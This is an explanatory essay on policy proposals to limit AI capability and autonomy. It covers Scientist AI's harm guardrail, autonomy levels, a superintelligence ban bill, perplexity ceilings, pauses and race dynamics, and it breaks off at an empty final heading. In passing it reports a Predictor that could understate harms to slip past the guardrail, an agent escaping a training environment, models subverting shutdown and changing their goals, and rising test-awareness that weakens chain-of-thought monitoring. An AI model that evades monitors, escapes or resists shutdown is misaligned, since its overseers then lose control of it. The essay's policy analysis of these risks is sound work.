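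Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here Q is the Predictor's answer, and P is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from its starting assumptions and the dataset D. This reasoner can still be wrong if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it does not distort its answers to bring about an outcome.

Two features of training are supposed to secure this honesty. First, software would label most of Scientist AI's training text as claims that someone made at a certain time and place, so that the Predictor treats a person's wish to survive as evidence about that person. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation as they do. Second, training would ignore the consequences of the Predictor's answers, including whether a user liked an answer or whether it led to a good result. This rules out much of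 the reinforcement learning that companies now use.

Separate code, which people can read and audit, would decide what to do with the predictions. It would ask the Predictor how likely a harm is if the system gives an answer and how likely it is if the system stays silent, then compare the two in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose that answering raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000:

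ln(0.001 ÷ 0.999) − ln(0.0001 ÷ 0.9999) ≈ −6.9 + 9.2 = 2.3

If the permitted increase were 2, the system would withhold the answer. The rule measures relative change, so it would also block an answer that raised a risk from one in a billion to one in a hundred million.

To get a catastrophe past this guardrail, the Predictor would have to understate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible Predictors do this, and that training never rewards such coordination. From these assumptions they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The proof does not cover ordinary mistakes or deliberate misuse. The safety argument also depends on labelling software that exists only as a list of requirements.

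Funding for Scientist AI is ahead of the engineering. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, and in September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. LawZero has so far published mainly theory. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November.

The first product will supervise agents rather than replace them. It will watch systems such as Claude and Gemini and block actions that look too risky. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes a tool that companies could attach to existing models, with an entirely new model as a later possibility. In *AI Safety* (2026), researchers likewise treat Scientist AI as a supervisor that might, for example, assess an agent's proposal to install a software patch, and they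 want independent checks alongside it. Such supervision may be very useful, but it gives companies a way to run systems with all three of Aguirre's properties, whereas he wanted at least one to be missing.

Scientist AI also does not limit intelligence. LawZero holds that understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" can exist without any preference about how the world turns out. One use described in the 2025 paper is helping to build superintelligent AI more safely. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could put the Predictor inside an agent. Still, an inspector could at least read the training code and check that no reward depends on consequences.

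### Bounded AI

Another proposal, bounded AI, tries to combine limits on ability with limits on use. It represents every AI system as a point in a space with one dimension for each skill. Its proponents hope that one region of this space contains systems able enough to deliver many of the benefits of superintelligence but too weak in certain skills to cause damage that people could not stop. They cite AlphaFold as a system already in that region.

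A developer would have to specify how large the system's effects can be inside and outside its field, and how people could interrupt it in each case. The less certain the limits on its effects, the better the means of interruption would have to be. Specifying all this requires a good understanding of the field. Nobody understands AI safety research well enough, so the proposal excludes automating it fully, though it might allow automating some of the subtasks.

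Proponents of the safe region acknowledge that its existence is a conjecture. They also recognise that in medical research or software for life-critical systems, useful skills are hard to separate from harmful ones. Their optimism came partly from the uneven abilities of models in early 2025, when a system could answer doctoral-level questions but still play noughts and crosses badly. Those gaps were accidents of training, whereas a ceiling would require developers to create such gaps deliberately and maintain them.

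### Grading autonomy

Limiting autonomy requires a scale to measure it, and engineers have used such scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines. For AI agents, it adopts a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which is based on what is left for the user to do.

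They illustrate it with one imaginary agent, keeping the model, the tools and the computer the same throughout. The user always asks for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the division of work changes:

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and code while the user plans and leads the research |
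| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the user edits, then shares the work |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice; the user can pause it but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone except when it needs a password or a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report; the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. They also distinguish it from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which depends partly on an agent's tools. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while a well-equipped agent that keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

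Under one proposal, a third party would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent along with evidence of how it behaves, and the certifier would run its own private tests. A new tool or a different environment can change the agent's behaviour, so either would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it.

The proposed test does not fully separate autonomy from ability. An evaluator first lets the agent attempt tasks alone. If the agent succeeds often enough, it counts as level 5. If not, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it succeeds. An agent whose software forces it to wait for permission would fail the first round because of its design, but one that merely tends to ask might pass if it is able enough to work alone. A weak agent would get a low grade because it needs help.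 Better models would therefore tend to score higher even if their developers had made no decision about autonomy.

The levels are also a weaker guide to danger than their order suggests. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs one click of approval to do so. The two are on different levels but pose similar risks if the user always approves, so requiring approval protects people only if approvers pay attention.

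*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) argues against AI systems that develop their own objectives and lack responsible human oversight. Systems that develop their own objectives are at the highest of three levels on a scale from 1990. Those at the lowest level achieve objectives that people set, and those at the middle level also adapt to changes in their environment. Adewumi and colleagues worry most that a system could replace the goal people gave it with one that harms humanity, and they cite tests in which leading models changed their goals. They also cite an analysis by Mitchell and colleagues, who found that risks to people increase with a system's autonomy.

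An agent at Feng's level 5 need not be fully autonomous in this sense, because a user still gives it the task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That claim is easier to defend if "fully autonomous" means choosing one's own objectives than if it means finishing a job without help. "Own objectives" is also unclear, since any agent with a long task has to set itself smaller goals. Adewumi and colleagues consider lethal weapons at the middle level an existential threat if nobody oversees them, so for weapons they would base the limit on oversight rather than on who chose the objective.

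Whether a grade applies to the model or to its deployment depends on which definition a regulator adopts. Feng's levels describe a deployment, because the same weights can be deployed at any of the five. The three-level scale describes a complete system, and the ban based on it also depends on the people overseeing that system. Aguirre's test comes closest to describing the model, since it is based on what people could easily make the model do, but the result changes whenever someone writes a better scaffold.

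A limit on deployment is much easier to write down than a limit on capability. For example, an auditor can test the rule "The agent must ask before it spends money", and a company running the agent on its own servers can enforce it. But if the developer has released the weights, whoever downloads them decides when the agent has to ask.

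## The case for limiting measured capability

Rules about scope and autonomy govern how developers build a system and how people deploy it. Other proposals would limit how capable the system is, regardless of its design or who runs it. Their supporters want a rule that applies to the ability people fear, or to the closest measurable substitute.

### Superintelligence in a bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a bill in Britain also seeks a ban.

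*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill, gives two definitions, and a system that met either would be illegal. The first covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

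The human-level definition sets a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system only has to match people, and only across a broad range of tasks. Today's leading models may well do that already, depending on which people and which tasks a court picks. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that in November a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which very few people would attempt. A company's lawyers could point to weaknesses, such as the lack of long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5. Kahn also notes that many models remain poor at basic office tasks, but a broad range of tasks need not include office work.

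Sanders and Casar probably did not mean to ban models already on sale, because a ban covering all the leading models would leave little for the separate pause on advanced AI to stop. Sen. Bernie Sanders' press release announcing the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", a higher bar than matching it. The press release also includes systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban, whereas under the summary the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability. The difference matters greatly to developers because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and the agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

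The words "can easily be modified" close a loophole. Without them, a company could release a model just under the limit and leave its customers to add a scaffold that pushes it over. But "easily" is open to interpretation. If distillation at DeepSeek's reported price of about $10,000 counts as easy, a model's legal status depends on what other models exist. An open-weight model that was legal when released could become illegal a year later because people could now distil a newer, stronger model into it. This could happen without any action by the developer, who could not recall the copies.

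Nobody can safely test whether a system meets the disempowerment definition, and the same is true of the definition in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. "Undermining" might also seem to cover a program that breaks into government networks, although a court would probably read the word as describing one way of disempowering humanity, which is a far greater effect than a break-in. Unlike the draft treaty, the summary of the bill has no numerical limits that could be used in place of the definition.

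Official language adds to the confusion. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that AI companies agreed under the White House Accord to establish safety standards and best practices. The Accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so a ban on superintelligence in that sense would cover even spam filters.

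| Where the definition appears | What counts | Does it cover today's leading models? |
|---|---|---|
| Usual meaning | Greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive domains | Probably not yet |
| Human-level definition, Sanders and Casar | Matches people across a broad range, or easily could | Probably |
| Disempowerment definition, Sanders and Casar | Could disempower humanity | Nobody can test this directly |
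| Press release, Sen. Bernie Sanders | Surpasses human intelligence, among other criteria | Depends on the comparison |
| Draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | Could plan and carry out humanity's destruction | Nobody can test this directly |
| White House Accord | AI in general | Yes |

### Limits relative to people

OpenAI's leaders, Altman and company president Greg Brockman, have proposed looser limits. Their *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, calls for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They assume that companies will build systems more capable than people, which Sanders and Casar want to forbid, and ask how much more capable those systems should be.

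Altman and Brockman propose that the limits should change over time and that developers should have to show their safeguards are good enough before passing each successive threshold. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that the first one should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman do not say where that first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

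That is a little harsh, since requiring a company to prove something before it proceeds is a real constraint if someone else judges the proof. Constantin reports that OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Still, the phrase "relative to people" could weaken any numerical limit OpenAI eventually sets. People can do more when they work with AI, so if the comparison is with people who have AI assistants, each new model raises the limit on the next.

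### What log-perplexity measures

Altman and Brockman want to track progress with perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". The idea comes from Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text in pretraining, and that most other work developers do on the model only harnesses that intelligence. So he reasons that measuring how well a model predicts text measures the source of its other abilities.

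A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To score it, testers take text that it has not seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. The model's log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and n is the number of tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that, after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 0.10, then gives "like" 0.50 and "chocolate" 0.05:

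(2.30 + 0.69 + 3.00) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.00

A model that gave "chocolate" 0.10 and did equally well on the other words would score 1.77. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Plain perplexity is e raised to this number. Engineers also call log-perplexity the "loss", because pretraining consists of reducing it.

Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's own models on a fixed sample of text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures, and 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 "困惑度" 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, matches them with the abilities that appeared at each stage. The middle column converts each score into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean):

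| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | 45% or more | Major gains in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

A model that can hold a conversation and a model that can solve problems mathematicians have spent years on differ by only ten percentage points in next-token accuracy. Anyone setting a limit on this scale would have to choose and measure it to about two decimal places.

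They would also have to act quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI's log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in about six.

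Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in that range and writes that he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well there, and models to become more aware that they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to stay within them until the ability to understand and monitor AI reaches some concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having software or people read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, adds that companies would check one another's safety claims. Pachocki, like Altman and Brockman, doesn't specify what the first limit should be.

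### Why not simply count compute?

The main advantage of perplexity over training compute is that it reflects improvements in training methods. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, a compute cap could allow the new model even though it blocked the old one, while a perplexity cap would treat them the same. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity much better than compute alone because more efficient use of compute appears to account for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

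Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A benchmark becomes useless when models answer all of its questions, but no model is close to predicting every token. Developers can also measure loss before post-training begins. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calling loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in return.

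Forecasting a model's loss is easier than forecasting what a model with that loss can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, pointed out in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This seems to be the most serious problem with using loss as a ceiling. OpenAI could match capabilities to losses only after it had built the models, but the people who set a ceiling need to know what a model will be able to do before anyone builds it.

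Pachocki concedes several weaknesses, according to 杨. Perplexity does not correspond directly to practical tasks. Techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning can greatly improve a model's results without changing its perplexity. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, also. Even an ideal predictor would make errors, because some of any text is unpredictable, such as a password or an arbitrary file name. Near the lowest possible perplexity, a small drop may bring a large gain in intelligence.

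The same drop in score can be a large or small improvement, depending on where the unknown floor is. If the floor is at 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.68 halves its avoidable error, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the floor is at 0.30, the same step cuts avoidable error by only about 17%, from 0.46 to 0.38. OpenAI's published scores fit either case, so people choosing between a limit of 0.70 and one of 0.68 would not know whether the difference was minor.

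### What the score misses

Log-perplexity is a property of the base model, and much of the recent progress has come after pretraining. Lorica compares GPT-4o with o3, which reasons at length before it answers. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the move to reasoning models, since GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with a pretraining score not much better.

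If companies had agreed in 2023 never to go much below GPT-4's score, they could have kept the agreement and still built almost everything that OpenAI released over the next two and a half years. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies in this direction. They would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for a second limit that covers post-training, but he has not yet said what it would be.

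### Comparing one company with another

A common limit also requires scores that are comparable across companies. At present they aren't, partly because each developer uses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that two equally capable models can have very different losses if their vocabularies differ in size. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a direct comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit.

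Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms for the whole passage add up to 120 for both. One company's tokenizer cuts the passage into 150 tokens and the other's into 200:

120 ÷ 150 = 0.80

120 ÷ 200 = 0.60

A limit of 0.70 would ban the second model and allow the first, though they predict equally well. Dividing by characters fixes this, giving 0.20 for both models if the passage has 600 characters. Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI employees quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. He accepts that the rule can be adjusted, but thinks a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why it needs changing to be fair.

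The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz worries that the scores might not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut text into fewer tokens, which raises the score per token. If OpenAI made no correction, the later models predict text better than their scores suggest, and the flat stretch after GPT-4 understates how much they improved.

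Choosing the test text is harder than correcting for tokenizers. OpenAI took its sample from its own codebase, which it has good reason to keep private, because a model trained on the test text will predict it too well. But other companies then can't repeat the measurement, and a score on one company's code may depend partly on how much similar code was in a model's training data. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts this himself. A workable standard would probably need a larger, more varied set of texts, which an independent body would keep secret and use to test every company's models. The score would still be an average, so a model with dangerous skill in virology might predict general text no better than other models do.

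A ceiling also reverses the usual incentive to cheat, because a company trying to stay under it gains if its model looks worse on the test. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities its developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures. If he is right, testing on secret texts and having access to the training records would make cheating considerably harder.

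### Thresholds in company frameworks

O'Shei would rather test whether a system can complete tasks and respect the limits on its access in an isolated environment, since perplexity cannot show how an agent will behave once it has access to other software. Company safety frameworks already work somewhat like this. A company picks a danger, such as help with biological weapons or AI that automates AI research, and defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious. The company tests its models as it develops them, and a model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards before development or release can continue.

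OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the lower one, called High, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Two managers could easily disagree about whether a model had done that. The upper threshold, called Critical, is more exact. One way to reach it is for AI to let OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

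Few thresholds in these frameworks are numerical. Most are descriptions, like that of the research assistant, and people have to judge whether a model fits them. Even with a numerical threshold, it may be unclear whether it has been crossed. According to Kahn, METR estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, but said the true figure could be anything from a 30% increase to a tripling. That whole range is below a fivefold speed-up, but the best independent estimate could not have established whether Anthropic had crossed a twofold threshold.

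METR also worked under restrictions. Anthropic did not let it assess how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, or publish the company's estimate of its progress on fundamental algorithms. Outsiders need this kind of information to apply such a threshold. Tests of the model itself may also fail to bring out some of its abilities.

Several companies have made promises that are, on paper, conditional capability ceilings. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes what each said it would do if the technology outran its safeguards. Meta would "stop development", OpenAI would "halt further development", and Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". According to the release, none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up its promise. OpenAI's pause in September is some evidence against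 this, though the company itself decided when to stop and when to start again.

### Limiting the pace

Stein-Perlman thinks limits on the models a company may create are a fundamentally bad way to slow AI down, because researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit held. Progress could then be fast once the limit lifted or someone stole their work. He also sees no good way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He would prefer caps on compute or, failing that, "deployment lags", which are delays before companies put new models to use.

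Anthropic is trying a delay of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. The delay is meant to interrupt the loop in which each new model helps to build the next. The rule is easy to write down because it requires counting only the days between a model's completion and its first use in research, not measuring the model's ability. An inspector would need to see the company's internal records, and the rule would have to cover unfinished versions of the model, which researchers could otherwise use during the wait.

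However, at the rate Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI, log-perplexity falls by only about 0.006 in two weeks, a tenth of the drop from 0.76 to 0.70. Anthropic's two-week wait would slow progress less than a complete stop of the same length, because people and older models would keep working.

The SAFE AI Act, a broader proposal before Congress as a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A limit on growth needs a scale, as a limit on level does, but a less demanding one. Mowshowitz argues that the change in a company's scores from one of its models to the next matters most at first, and for that purpose it hardly matters if a rival uses a different tokenizer or test code. Log-perplexity alone would still be a poor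 choice, since it would have shown very little growth at OpenAI in the years when reasoning models arrived.

Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If OpenAI's log-perplexity kept falling at its recent rate, the government could not limit anything until about a year after the company had passed through the range where Pachocki expects new and unknown capabilities.

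## The case that ceilings will not hold or are not worth their cost

Every proposal so far assumes that a limit would last long enough to be useful. Critics doubt this because customers want systems that act on their own and developers not bound by the limit would carry on regardless. Others think even a lasting limit would be the wrong policy because it would cost a great deal and governments could protect people better in other ways.

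### The pull towards agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to an idea from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky observed that a program like Google Maps scores the possible routes, then displays the best one. An agent would drive you there instead. Because programmers can separate scoring options from acting on them, Karnofsky thought they could build a very capable AI that only displayed its results, and that it would be far safer than an agent. His "tool" always lacks autonomy, whereas Aguirre's tool AI may lack generality or capability instead.

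Gwern's economic objection starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Suppose a human reviewer takes half the time in a process and AI software takes the rest. Making the software ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast software could only double its speed. Removing the reviewer at the start would also double the speed, but removing the reviewer after the tenfold improvement makes the process a further 11 times as fast. So the faster the AI gets, the greater the speedup a company gets from removing the person who checks it.

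Human checks also become less useful as programs improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, human players once added a great deal by choosing among the moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also mostly want the result rather than advice on how to get it.

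His other objection is that agents will also be more intelligent, because learning involves choices. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point to within one degree, in a range of 1,000 degrees. If it receives measurements at random temperatures, it needs roughly 1,000 of them. If it can choose each temperature, it can halve the range every time and finish in ten. Gwern cites theoretical results like this for toy problems, but the gains he cites for real experiments are smaller, around 50% in good cases. He adds a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and just answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is.

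A developer could keep much of this gain in intelligence under a law that limited AI autonomy in the outside world, because many of the "actions" on Gwern's list happen entirely inside a computer. For example, a network chooses which part of an image to examine, or a training program chooses the next batch of examples. AlphaGo, his best-known case, reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself, but its choices affect only a board game. Bengio's Predictor would lose more of the gain, since its training ignores the consequences of its answers.

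The economic objection is harder to escape, but a law can block the step from "users prefer agents" to "companies supply them". Gwern accepts that "legal regulation" and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and claims only that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. Plenty of laws forbid profitable activities. If every company in a country has to keep a person in charge of large payments, none of them loses customers to a domestic rival that doesn't.

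A ban on agents would have another weakness. Karnofsky observes that programmers can easily set the second step to "display", but they can just as easily set it to "execute". If a law allowed superhuman planners and forbade only agents, a short piece of software could turn a planner into an agent. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a growing stock of planning ability that would make the first real agents much more dangerous. Its author considers the odd conclusion that people should hurry to build agents before the stock gets larger. A more natural conclusion is that a limit on autonomy also needs some limit on capability.

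There is similar pressure towards generality. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the history of computing as a "ladder of generality", in which each rung reduces the work needed to make a computer do something new. A company that wants a translation program can now get one from a general language model with almost no effort, so it has little reason to pay for a specialised one. The paper notes that this hasn't happened where mistakes have serious consequences. Driverless cars took more than two decades because developers had to prove them safe on real roads at each stage. A ceiling on generality would probably meet least resistance in such fields, where companies need specialised engineering anyway.

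### Restraint by some and not others

A national law does not bind foreign competitors, and the fear of losing to them is the most common reason for opposing a limit. Anthropic's chief executive makes this argument even though he also wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. The argument holds only if some developers are outside the limit, they are close behind the leaders, and customers can switch to them.

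Switching is easy. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details. Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and could replace most of them almost immediately, though one would take six months. The company behind the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one from Moonshot AI, which the public learned only when an independent developer recognised it. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, so their accounts would not have shown officials that they used these models.

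These companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and good enough. They were not avoiding an American ceiling, since none exists, and answering questions about holiday lets takes far less capability than a ban on superintelligence would need to restrict. The House report therefore shows how quickly work could move to Chinese models if a low cap made American ones worse or more expensive, but it is weaker evidence against a high cap. The committees want more American capability, and their recommendations include an American open-weight programme (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

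Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability, but this gave defenders only months of extra time. Five months later, according to the House report, an American developer found that a free model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level.

In the same report, the committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, which Chinese developers queried on a large scale through fake accounts. If so, a ceiling on American models would also slow Chinese developers by leaving them less to copy. It wouldn't stop their own research, and nobody knows how much of their progress comes from that research rather than from copying.

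Anthropic's recent six-week pause in pretraining suggests how much one company can achieve alone. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On those figures, the pause takes up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

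It is tempting to read this as proof that rivals will simply overtake a company that stops. The estimate is about something else. Anthropic delayed one training run while its research continued, so it lost very little of what drives progress in the model. Lifland also thinks the figure is slightly too low. Waiting periods like Anthropic's 14-day one do better because they apply to every new model:

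| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide distributions, and they assume that the waits continue throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and estimated that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland uses his estimate to argue for stronger limits. He concludes that the world needs many years of slowdown, which no American company's lead can provide, so he wants an international agreement.

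### Carlsmith's reply

In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, accepts that rivals make restraint difficult. But he argues that if building superintelligence might kill everyone, including the winner, the AI race is not the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

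His example has two countries. If yours builds superintelligence and the other doesn't, the risk of extinction is 50%. If the other country builds it first, the risk is 60%. If neither rushes, it falls to 10%. To see what follows, suppose your government values a future that it leads at 100, a shared one at 70, one that its rival leads at 40 and extinction at zero. Suppose also that if both rush, each has an even chance of being first. Your government's expected values are then:

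| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 16) ÷ 2 = 33 |

Each government does best by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes or waits. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and two governments that trust each other can both hold back without either wanting to cheat. With these risks, waiting is still the better response to a waiting rival as long as a government values the shared future at more than 56. But a government that thinks superintelligence is safe would score rushing at 100 and waiting at 70, so trusting its rival would not persuade it to wait. The argument depends on both governments taking the danger seriously, and Carlsmith admits that one of them may not.

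From this he concludes that governments should at least build the means to slow AI down if the evidence shows that they must. He thinks limits on computing power could give reasonable confidence for a few years, perhaps longer, though better training methods would gradually weaken them. Those years would be the most valuable ones for safety research, so a limit that stops working after five years may still have served its purpose, even though it failed as a permanent ban. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies similarly ask the American government to support international work on the tools for slowing down together, because they say competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

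Carlsmith is less hopeful about deciding when to lift restrictions. Inside one country, a company can show its secret methods to a neutral regulator. The United States and China have no such neutral party, and if Chinese inspectors review an American training method, the US government will assume that China's government has it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would face this problem, since it relies on joint inspections of training code. A flat ban reveals fewer secrets, but it gives nobody a way to approve a safe system. Carlsmith worries most that an international body strong enough to enforce these restrictions, or a single country that enforced them by military superiority, would hold a dangerous amount of power.

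### Regulating use instead

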